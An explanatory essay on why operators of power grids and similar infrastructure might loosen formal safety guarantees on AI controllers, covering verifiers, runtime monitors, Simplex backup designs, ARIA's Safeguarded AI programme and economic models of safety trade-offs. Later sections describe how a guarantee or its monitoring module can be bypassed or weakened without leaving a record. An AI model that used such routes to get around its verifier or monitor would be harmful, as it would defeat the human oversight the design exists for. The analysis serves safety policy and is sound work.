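# Economic pressure to relax formal safety guarantees on AI systems that run infrastructure

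## What does a guarantee on an AI controller consist of, and who can change it?

Power grids, railways and chemical plants depend on control systems, which read measurements and send commands to machinery. In an AI controller, a neural network or some other learned component chooses at least some of those commands. It may run the process more cheaply than hand-written rules do, but engineers cannot predict its behaviour by reading its code. One proposed answer is a formal safety guarantee, which is a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that the controller will keep the process within stated limits. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the controller and earns money from it (such as a grid company), can show this proof to a regulator as evidence of safety. But the limits also rule out some profitable actions, so once the system is earning money, the operator may loosen them,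 accept more risk or switch the checking off. How easily that could happen depends on what the guarantee contains.

### The components of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for guarantees of this kind. Suppose, for example, that a regional grid company uses an AI to dispatch power. Every five minutes, the AI decides how much each power station and battery should supply to meet demand at the lowest cost. If it overloads a transmission line, the line overheats and protective equipment disconnects it. The power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may also overload, and a blackout can spread.

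The framework has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the controller's actions affect the world, which here includes how power flows through the lines, how demand varies and how often equipment fails. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable and how improbable the unacceptable ones must be. The verifier is a program that checks whether the controller meets the specification, given the world model. In the strongest versions, it checks a certificate, which is a proof detailed enough for a machine to follow every step. An untrusted AI can do the hard work of finding the proof. Checking it is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that this takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

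In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model *m* takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set instead of a single distribution lets engineers leave open what they do not know, such as how households will respond to a new tariff. A policy *π* is the controller's rule for choosing actions from past observations. The specification gives each pair (*π*, *m*) a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set". People have to choose which values are permissible, because the mathematics does not determine them. Dalrymple and colleagues say this choice should ideally come from collective deliberation about the risks a society will accept.

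Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme on such systems, gives the guarantee in a compact form. In slightly simplified notation:

∀*C* ∈ *I*: Pr(unsafe trajectory | the controller runs in *C*) ≤ *p*

The guarantee is that, for every environment *C* in a stated set *I*, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most *p*. For the grid, *I* might contain every level of demand up to that of the coldest winter evening on record, combined with the loss of any one line. Ordinary testing, by contrast, samples only some conditions. "Tolerance" refers both to *p* and to physical limits in the specification, such as the highest temperature a line may reach. The safety margin is the distance the company keeps between normal operation and the point where harm begins.

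Dalrymple's worked example sets the tolerance, *p*, at 1 in 10,000. This is the maximum allowed probability that somebody comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If an AI dispatcher on a power grid did nothing, supply and demand would drift apart and almost everybody would lose power, so hardly any harm the AI caused would count against it. A sensible specification would compare the AI with the dispatchers it replaces. Changing the comparison changes what the proof establishes, even though *p* stays the same.

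The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> over *n* steps. With an error rate of one in a million per five-minute step, the allowance for model error over the 288 steps of a day is nearly 3 in 10,000, already more than the whole tolerance in Dalrymple's example.

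### The monitor and the backup controller

A proof covers the grid only as the model describes it, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation for signs that the model is inaccurate. If it finds any, the AI must hand over control. Nobody can simply switch off the dispatcher of a live grid, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the grid to a safe state.

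Control engineers have an established design for this, the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that checks for imminent violations of the safety constraints and a switch that then hands the plant from a complex controller to a safety controller. In the traditional version, engineers verify the safety controller and the switching logic in advance and leave the complex controller unverified. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies the design to a small power network run by a neural controller. The researchers proved the safety controller safe with a barrier certificate, a function that marks off a region of states the system cannot leave while that controller is in charge, and derived the switching conditions from it automatically. In an industry-standard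 power simulator, the network stayed safe even when they subjected the neural controller to adversarial attacks.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require even the backup to be verified in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes.) On the grid, each five-minute round would go as follows.

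1. The AI dispatcher proposes a command.
2. The backup controller takes that command as a first step and adds a plan for reaching a state in which the grid can stay safe indefinitely.
3. A decision module checks the whole sequence against the system model, allowing for every disturbance the model admits.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the grid. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the last sequence that passed.

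Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that the decision module is correct and that operation begins with a safe plan already stored. The proof works by induction, because the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another. It also relies on an accurate model of the system, as the researchers acknowledge. In one of their simulations, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision when unsupervised. Under the black-box design, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle and kept 1,500 feet apart.

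A module that rejected every proposal would be safe but useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the AI keeps full control: its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components will sometimes fail to meet these conditions, and the backup will then take over even though the AI's command would have done no harm. In Dalrymple's account, the backup is optimised only to be verifiably safe, so an unnecessary switch probably means more expensive power for the grid company until the AI regains control. Finding a safe plan may also be harder for a grid than for a car, which can pull over and stop. A grid would have to fall back on something like a cautious schedule with ample reserve.

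Much of the guarantee may depend on this machinery for some time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) reports that complete verification of realistic systems with learned components "remains out of reach". It proposes a Simplex-style loop that leaves the learned controller unverified but lets it control the system only when the safety conditions hold.

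### What people can alter

Six parts of the guarantee depend on human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues say who should set the acceptable risk, but for several of the others, the decision-maker listed in the table is inferred from who has the data, the software or the control room.

| Part | A strict setting on the grid | A looser setting | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of environments (*I*) | All recorded weather, with any one line out of service | The same, without the rarest storms | Engineers who write the world model, with outside auditors |
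| Definition of harm | Any loss of supply to customers | Only outages longer than an hour | Regulator, after public consultation |
| Tolerance (*p*, or a physical limit) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Regulator, after public consultation |
| Time horizon | One year | One day, renewed daily, with the same *p* | Operator, with the regulator's approval |
| Rigour of the checking | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure | An estimate from simulated tests | Supplier of the verifier, or a certification body |
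| Rule for when checking applies | Every command, with the backup in charge if a check fails or runs late | Commands go through when a check runs late | Operator's control room |

Changing the time horizon can loosen a guarantee a great deal without changing *p*. If a company renews a certificate every day, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on each certificate allows a yearly risk of up to 3.65 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent if the same bound covers the whole year. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless recommend short horizons because these make verification easier and its results more reliable, and because a system that fails re-verification at the end of its term can shut down or move to a safe mode. A regulator would have to look at the horizon and *p* together to tell whether a change improves the guarantee or loosens it.

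It is just as easy for outsiders to misjudge how rigorous a guarantee is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and randomised test suites at level 3. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possible situations it has not covered. They grade world models and specifications the same way. An operator could keep a first-rate verifier and still end up with a much weaker guarantee by replacing an audited world model with a black-box simulator trained on data.

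A relaxation is any change that permits actions the earlier guarantee ruled out, whether or not the change can be justified. A relaxation backed by new evidence that the system still meets its risk target is a recalibration. For example, sensors might show that wind cools a particular power line more than its designers assumed, so the line can carry more power at the same risk. A waiver is official permission, usually temporary, to operate outside the specification. A bypass means running the system with the verifier or the backup switched off or ignored.

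The framework guards against quiet relaxation by putting its assumptions in writing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that regulators and the public can audit an explicit specification and challenge its premises, as they do with risk assessments in other hazardous industries. Dalrymple's design for the British programme keeps world models and specifications under version control, with people reviewing every change. It also includes what he calls a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes by which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk and decide whether each new deployment goes ahead. A company that edits *p* or deletes a storm from *I* therefore leaves a trace, but one that bypasses the decision module may leave none. If the control room runs the AI without the module for an hour on a winter evening when supply is tight, the strict specification stays on file, the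 certificate remains valid, and there is no new deployment for the gate to review.

It therefore matters who controls each part, and whether that party can change it alone. A guarantee is binding if the operator cannot relax it without someone else's consent and if a breach has consequences for the operator. A proof does not provide either condition, so both have to come from law, contracts or the engineering around the controller.

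### The plan to win acceptance through infrastructure

The British programme, also called Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. It has £59 million and began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. In the programme's founding thesis, he argued that safety would not matter unless the safe system was an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. The programme set out to refute three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification would be uneconomic, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway.

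Infrastructure was the testing ground for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple looked for applications that were scientifically well understood, predictable in principle, and already run by controllers that could serve as a comparison, but where doubts about reliability were holding AI back. His list included real-time power dispatch. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) noted that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion over 2022/3, so even small improvements could save huge sums. The programme was to end with a demonstration in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

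The larger aim was to change how the world develops AI, and profit was part of this safety strategy. Dalrymple expected a scientific consensus to form around guaranteed systems if they could capture more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI and make powerful AI safe to release within 15 years. In a simple game-theoretic model, rival developers could then rationally agree to keep to guaranteed systems.

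The applications strand got as far as research projects. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) counted nine teams across the UK. One works on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's page from Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab, says that the learning methods best suited to the task lack safety guarantees, and that this is "preventing industrial adoption by system operators". If that is right, a guarantee has direct commercial value before deployment, because operators would not adopt these methods without one.

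The plan then changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected. ARIA stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models would probably soon supply the same abilities. It would instead build a broader set of verification tools, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect, among other things, the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The agency is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The existing infrastructure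 projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, now directs it.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach, in which AI acts only through a verifying safeguard, has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and control of physical systems remains a later ambition. That control would come from a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour carries a certificate. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people write and can rewrite. She also lists an open question for the programme, which is how verified products can enter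 real operation "without weakening the assurance and trust story that makes them valuable".

### The worry, and the state of deployment

Suppose the original plan had worked and the grid company had its certified dispatcher. Once the regulator approves the system, the guarantee has served its commercial purpose. From then on, the company's accounts show the cost of the limits every time the module rejects a profitable command, while the accidents that the limits prevent are rare and go unrecorded. The company also employs many of the people who understand the model. It can propose a slightly narrower set of environments, a more lenient definition of harm or a looser rule for late checks, each with a plausible engineering argument, and the verifier will accept a new proof against the new terms. The guarantee can therefore weaken without any error in the mathematics or bad intent. Because the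 loosened system is still certified, people may then trust it as much as they trusted the strict one. By that time, the region may rely so heavily on the AI's efficiency that withdrawing it would cause a crisis.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people have an incentive to disregard a costly safety measure, but they argue that much of the cost of formal guarantees is incurred only once, because checking each new system should be cheap after researchers have built the specifications and verification tools. This is a fair reply about the cost of checking, but it doesn't address the income the operator gives up by obeying the limits. That loss continues for as long as the limits rule out something profitable.

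The worry is about future systems, since no grid company appears to commercially run an AI dispatcher with a world model, specification, verifier and certificate of the kind described here. The microgrid controller of Damare and colleagues ran in a simulator, and ARIA cancelled the funding round that was to follow its first infrastructure projects. The project closest to industry on the agency's page is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a start-up is still building and testing with its partners. Individual components are further along. Designers of automatic controllers routinely use safety specifications, and in an American military research programme, formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

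## Why would an operator who profits from a guaranteed system weaken the guarantee?

AI is making it cheaper to prove that a system will stay within its guaranteed limits. But however cheap the proof becomes, the operator still gives up most of what it could have earned by running the system outside those limits.

### Cheaper proofs

Engineers can prove small pieces of software correct, but the effort has historically risen steeply with the size of the system. Ammann, in her revised thesis for the British programme, expects AI agents to change this. If she is right, certifying a grid dispatcher could become a minor item in the company's budget. Relaxing the guarantee would also become cheaper. As long as a new certificate takes specialists months, an operator who wants a higher limit has to pay for that work again. If an AI could find the new proof overnight, the operator could try several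 looser specifications and submit whichever earns the most.

Better methods can also recover some of the lost profit. A decision module with a crude model of the grid rejects many harmless commands, and a more accurate model would let them through at the same level of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends improving the performance of safe AI designs in general, so that developers give up less by choosing them. Some design choices, such as having models write out their reasoning, improve performance and also make the models easier for people to oversee. But some profitable commands are dangerous, and a useful limit has to block at least some of them.

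Researchers who model competition between AI developers call the extra cost of safety a "safety tax". In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) separate performance that comes from investment, such as buying more computing power, from performance that depends on where people let a system operate. For example, a carmaker could allow its self-driving mode only on motorways or also on city streets. The researchers expect that when performance depends on such choices, raising it makes any given level of safety more expensive. The same applies to a limit on how heavily an AI may load a power line, because the same AI on the same grid earns more under a looser limit.

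### What a limit on one power line is worth

In an invented example, a windy region produces power at £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and sends it to a city over a line with a safety limit of 500 megawatts (MW). When the city needs more than the line may carry, the grid company buys the rest from nearby gas plants at £60 per MWh. Each extra megawatt-hour sent over the line would save the company £40.

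Economists call this the shadow price of the limit, which is the extra profit the operator would gain if the limit were one unit looser. If *K*(*F*) is the lowest cost of meeting demand when the line limit is *F*, the shadow price is −d*K*/d*F*. Here it is £40 per megawatt for every hour the limit binds, and zero in hours when the city needs less than the line can carry. Software that optimises dispatch can calculate shadow prices as a by-product, so the company can see what each limit costs it hour by hour.

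Suppose the company raises the limit by 5 per cent, or 25 MW, and the limit binds for 4,000 hours a year. The company saves 25 × 4,000 × £40, or £4 million a year. If the heavier loading also raises the yearly chance of a £1 billion blackout from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, society's expected loss rises by £9.9 million a year. But the company pays only a tenth of the damage, through repairs, compensation and lost revenue, while households and businesses bear the rest.

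| Yearly effect of the higher limit | Society as a whole | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on power | £4m | £4m |
| Rise in expected blackout losses | £9.9m | £0.99m |
| Net result | £5.9m loss | £3.01m gain |

With these figures, the higher limit benefits society only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout, but the company profits as long as it adds less than 4 points. Between those two values, the company gains from a change that makes society as a whole worse off. The 5 per cent increase would stop being profitable if the company had to bear about 40 per cent of the damage, and liability law or insurance might raise its share to that level.

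The company also gets the savings long before a blackout is likely. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a blackout, and in that time it saves £40 million. A manager who moves to another job after five years has a 95 per cent chance of leaving before a blackout happens.

The company's engineers may sincerely believe that the higher limit raises the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, not 1 per cent. If they are right, society's expected loss rises by only £0.9 million and the change is worth making. Nobody can settle this disagreement by watching one line for a few years, and £4 million a year for the company depends on the lower estimate. The example also assumes that a small rise in loading sharply raises the risk. On a line with plenty of unused margin, another 25 MW might add almost no danger, and the higher limit would be a recalibration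 that benefits everybody.

### The promise before and after the licence

Before the company has a licence, a strict limit is in its interest, because the regulator will not approve the AI dispatcher without one and the company would earn nothing. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the safety tax is small or even negative when the market accepts only safe systems. They give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy if they lack either performance or safety. A company applying for a licence faces a similar market, with the regulator as its only customer.

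After approval, the same limit costs the company £4 million a year and brings it no further benefit. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when someone prefers it at the outset but later prefers to depart from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

A rough condition shows when the company will keep its promise. Let *g* be the yearly gain from breaking the limit, *q* the chance that the regulator detects the breach within the year, and *V* the value the company loses if that happens. Keeping the promise pays if

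*g* < *q* × *V*

In the grid example, *g* is £3.01 million after allowing for the company's share of the blackout risk. Suppose the AI dispatcher earns £10 million a year, the licence has ten years left, and the regulator will revoke it on discovering a breach. Ignoring interest, *V* is £100 million, so a 4 per cent yearly chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. With one year left on the licence, *V* falls to £10 million and the chance of detection must exceed 30 per cent.

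*V* also falls if the regulator is unlikely to carry out the threat. Once a region depends on the AI dispatcher, revoking the licence would hurt the customers the regulator is supposed to protect. If the company expects a £5 million fine instead, it will keep the promise only if the yearly chance of detection is above 60 per cent. That rate would be hard to achieve, because a bypass of the decision module may leave no record.

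*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), an economic study of American airlines, relates compliance with federal safety standards to the same considerations: the extra cost of complying, the probability of detection and the penalty. The condition is rough because it assumes that the company cares only about expected money and breaks the limit in secret. A company that openly applies for a higher limit risks no penalty, and the outcome depends on whether the regulator agrees.

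### ARIA's game between rival developers

In an appendix to ARIA's founding thesis, Dalrymple modelled a related decision as a game in which two players each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1. He also made the following assumptions:

- The chance of an accident is 0.6 per cent with a safe design and 50 per cent with a mainstream one.
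- A safe design keeps about 66 per cent of the value of mainstream AI. Dalrymple gets this figure by supposing that developers use only guaranteed systems for ten years, earn 16.9 per cent of the unconstrained value during that time, and then earn all of it. He discounts the future at 5.33 per cent a year.
- Players who choose the same design have equal chances of winning. A player with a safe design has a 5 per cent chance against a mainstream rival.
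- A player who loses to a mainstream rival keeps 10 per cent of the value if there is no accident. Losing to a safe design costs almost nothing, because its developers would share the benefits.

The expected payoffs for a player are:

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival chooses safe, a player gets 0.66 by choosing safe and 0.51 by choosing mainstream. The 0.51 comes mostly from a 95 per cent chance of winning multiplied by a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident, and the rare cases in which the safe rival wins add about 0.03. If the rival chooses mainstream, a player gets only 0.08 by choosing safe and 0.28 by choosing mainstream. It is therefore stable for both to choose safe or for both to choose mainstream, since neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists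 call this a stag hunt. Both players prefer mutual safety, but each will choose safe only if confident that the other will too.

The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident probability, which Dalrymple chose as a "minimally confident" figure rather than estimating it from data. If the players believe the probability is *a*, abandoning the safe design while the rival keeps it has a payoff of about 0.95 × (1 − *a*) + 0.03. This exceeds the 0.66 payoff from both staying safe when *a* is below about 34 per cent. For players who believe the danger is lower than that, mainstream AI is the better choice whatever the rival does. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose mainstream AI and end up worse off than if both had stayed safe.

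If the safe design keeps 90 per cent of the value instead of 66, the threshold is about 11 per cent by the same calculation. The threshold is close to the share of value that the safe design gives up, so reducing that share makes defection attractive to fewer people but does not remove the temptation. A lower discount rate has a similar effect. At 1 per cent, which Dalrymple also considers, ten years of lower returns matter much less and the safe design keeps about 92 per cent of the value.

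Later work on AI races also finds that firms' behavior depends on the level of danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In this model, perpetual racing is sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high. Firms also find it harder to keep a moderate pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

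Dalrymple built his game for rival developers of powerful AI, so applying it to infrastructure operators extends it beyond its original purpose. A regional grid company usually has no rival in its area and so faces no race, but it still has to choose between a safe design that earns less and a riskier one that earns more. Removing the rival while keeping Dalrymple's other numbers barely changes the 34 per cent threshold. A larger difference is that an accident in the game wipes out everything the player had to gain, whereas the grid company in the example pays only a tenth of the damage, so it would accept more risk than the game implies.

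Some operators have competitors, such as power producers selling into the same market or companies bidding for the contract to run a railway. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) modelled a race in which each firm raises its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes "enmity" in this model as how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Enmity is probably low between two railway companies, because losing a contract is much better for either of them than a fatal crash.

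Some experimental evidence also suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced against an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier actions and on their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Because the race was a stylised game, it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a company with engineers, lawyers and a regulator.

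### Spending a safety improvement on performance

A safety improvement can give an operator a reason to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) developed by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. The model starts from a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A research breakthrough shifts the curve so that any given level of performance becomes safer. A company can accept the extra safety, or it can engage in risk compensation, moving along the new curve to higher performance and taking on some of the old risk again. In the model, competition can push companies so far along the curve that the breakthrough leaves nobody any safer.

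The outcome depends on how far the companies were holding back on performance. In the model, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive at a point called the performance boundary. A company already at the boundary can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, so the improvement reduces risk. A cautious company well below the boundary has room to use the improvement for performance instead. Small safety advances may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among cautious ones, for whom only the largest advances are sure to help. In some versions of the model, an improvement even raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

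An operator under a strict guarantee is in the position of the cautious company. The line in the grid example could physically carry more than 500 MW, and only the specification prevents it. If better weather forecasts halve the risk at every level of loading, the company can argue for a higher limit that returns the risk to its original level. Raising the limit is legitimate if the original level was the agreed target and the forecasts are that good. But the public then gets cheaper power from the improvement and no additional safety. If the company overestimates how much the forecasts reduce the risk, the public ends up with more risk than before.

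Competition isn't necessary for this to happen. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single AI laboratory whose expected benefit is

e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> × (*C* + *k*)

Here *C* is how capable the system is or how widely the laboratory deploys it, and *S* is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The constant *k* is how much better the laboratory considers having no AI than having a catastrophe. The laboratory does best by setting *C* = *S* − *k*. If *k* is zero, the laboratory doubles *C* when safety work doubles, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe stays at about 37 per cent.

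If *k* is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With *k* at 0.5, raising *S* from 1 to 2 leads the laboratory to triple *C*, from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 per cent. A grid company would presumably have a positive *k*, since it would rather keep its old dispatcher than have a blackout. The size of the effect depends on the formula. With another formula that the essay discusses, the probability of avoiding catastrophe stays at two-thirds however much safety work people do.

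Readers of the essay objected that compensation requires people to be holding back already, and that AI developers are barely doing so. The essay's author agreed that the effect is probably weak for today's AI and may become stronger later. The objection has less force for certified infrastructure, because the specification exists to hold the controller back. The essay also covers the case in which *C* does not respond to safety work, so more of that work always reduces the risk. A limit that the operator cannot move would create this situation on the grid, so better forecasts would make the city safer.

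### Measured effects of financial pressure

No certified AI dispatcher appears to be in commercial use, so there are no records of operators loosening such guarantees for money. But researchers have studied whether companies become less safe when money is tight, mainly in airlines and ordinary workplaces.

Rose compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year, controlling for factors such as flight length and the improvement in aviation over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, this would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The basic estimate is only marginally statistically significant. But the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose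 compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it is unlikely to arise merely because good managers are good at both profit and safety.

The effect was strongest among the smaller carriers in the sample, where each additional percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents (hazardous events that stopped short of an accident). For the largest carriers, Rose found no clear relation between profit and accidents. She suggests that these carriers may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors watched them more closely. Either explanation could apply to a national grid company.

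Airlines in serious financial trouble may be safer than those close to their profit targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident was 7 per cent lower. The risk was highest near the target, where a small saving could decide whether the airline reached it. Madsen doubts that people in these companies consciously sacrifice safety to meet a financial target.

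Research on workplace injuries suggests a similar danger when firms are close to a target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury and illness rates in American firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than in firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their summary of the study, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the difference in injury rates at roughly 12 per cent. To illustrate the effect of a near miss, they cite a 22 per cent fall in eBay's share price when its results for one quarter were a penny short of the forecast. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision.

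Debt can also put pressure on safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) linked government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the firms that owned the workplaces. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces rose the following year by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. Because this could have other causes, Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed the cash available to some firms and not others: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in the oil price. Broadly, injuries fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less, especially in firms with heavy debts.

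The evidence is mixed. In Cohn and Wardlaw's own data, the general link between cash flow and injuries disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports their general conclusion, finding that safety worsened after firms broke the conditions of their loans and their creditors pressed them to cut costs.

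These studies fit the grid example only in part. In the example, the company gains by raising the limit whether it is rich or poor, but Rose found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. Profit by itself does not seem to make companies careless. The greater danger may come in a bad year, or when the company is just short of a target and managers know that raising a limit would bring in £4 million a year. The studies also concern slow neglect of maintenance, training and supervision, which is easy to hide and hard for a firm to measure. An explicit specification with a record of every change would make a decision to relax safety more visible.

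### Forces that favour keeping the limit

Companies also lose money when they are unsafe. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to watch an airline's safety, and that a safer airline may pay lower premiums and wages and charge higher fares. These pressures weaken when the airline knows more about its safety than these groups do. A public certificate could help close that gap if outsiders can also see the specification it is based on.

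Accidents reduce a firm's value. Cohn and Wardlaw found that value was 6.1 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in a firm's injury rate, although they cannot rule out other explanations. The loss matters more to managers when they feel it directly. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in firms that relied on government contracts. Governments often exclude companies with poor safety records from bidding. A grid company depends on government approval at least as heavily as these contractors do, although its household customers can't switch to another company after a blackout, as airline passengers can after a crash.

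Rose also found no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. Competition increased, but federal safety regulation continued. This suggests that commercial pressure does not always reduce safety.

A monopoly may have less reason to weaken a safety guarantee than a company with competitors. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, two competitors with similar abilities may cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other. If one of them receives a large enough subsidy, it no longer has to worry about losing and can spend freely on safety, which brings the risk of disaster close to zero. A regional grid company is in a similar position without a subsidy. It has no competitors, and its regulator can allow it to recover the cost of safety from customers.

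The regulator can also change how much the company gains from raising the limit. Suppose it requires the company to pass three-quarters of any saving on to customers through lower bills. In the grid example, the company would then keep £1 million a year from the higher limit, but its expected blackout losses would rise by £0.99 million, so it would gain almost nothing. A company's interests match society's when its share of the savings equals its share of the damage. But many regulators let companies keep what they save, to encourage efficiency. If the regulator fixes the grid company's revenue for five years at a time, the company keeps the whole £4 million a year as profit until the next review.

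## How can a guarantee be weakened while the proof still checks?

A verifier establishes that a given controller meets a given specification in a given world model. It does not check whether the regulator approved that specification, or whether someone recently made the world model more optimistic. An operator who wants to earn more can therefore weaken the guarantee by changing the specification or the world model, without altering the verifier.

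Some of these changes don't need a new proof. The guarantee on the grid dispatcher is that the probability of harm is at most *p* in every environment in the set *I*. If that guarantee holds, it still holds when fewer outcomes count as harm, when environments are removed from *I*, or when *p* is raised. Every controller that passed before still passes, and so do some that would have failed. The operator gains because some of the newly acceptable controllers earn more.

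### Harm, tolerance and environments

Suppose the grid company's specification counts any loss of supply as harm, and the company persuades the regulator to count only outages longer than an hour. The company has a reasonable case, since short interruptions rarely hurt anybody. But cutting off a district for fifty minutes is a cheap way to relieve an overloaded line, and the new definition allows the AI dispatcher to do this whenever it saves money. Software that minimises cost will use any cheap action the specification allows, so a change that engineers meant as tidying up could affect how the dispatcher behaves every day. The edit appears in the specification's history, but its effects are harder to find if the regulator's outage statistics use the same definition, because they then leave out the fifty-minute outages too.

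Raising *p*, the yearly risk of a blackout, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 changes a single number, and anybody who compares the two versions will see it. Operators would not notice the difference from experience for a long time, because at either level a grid has at least a 90 per cent chance of going a century without a blackout.

The total risk can also grow while *p* stays the same, as happens when the company renews a certificate every day or divides the grid. If it splits its network into ten districts and certifies each at 1 in 10,000, the chance of harm somewhere can approach 1 in 1,000. The company can also use up the slack between the proven bound and the tolerance. Suppose its first dispatcher had a proven bound of 1 in 50,000, and the company later installs a more profitable one that only just meets the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The specification always allowed this, so the switch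 is not a relaxation, but the proven bound is now five times higher. Only a comparison of the two certificates would reveal the increase, because the specification's history shows no change.

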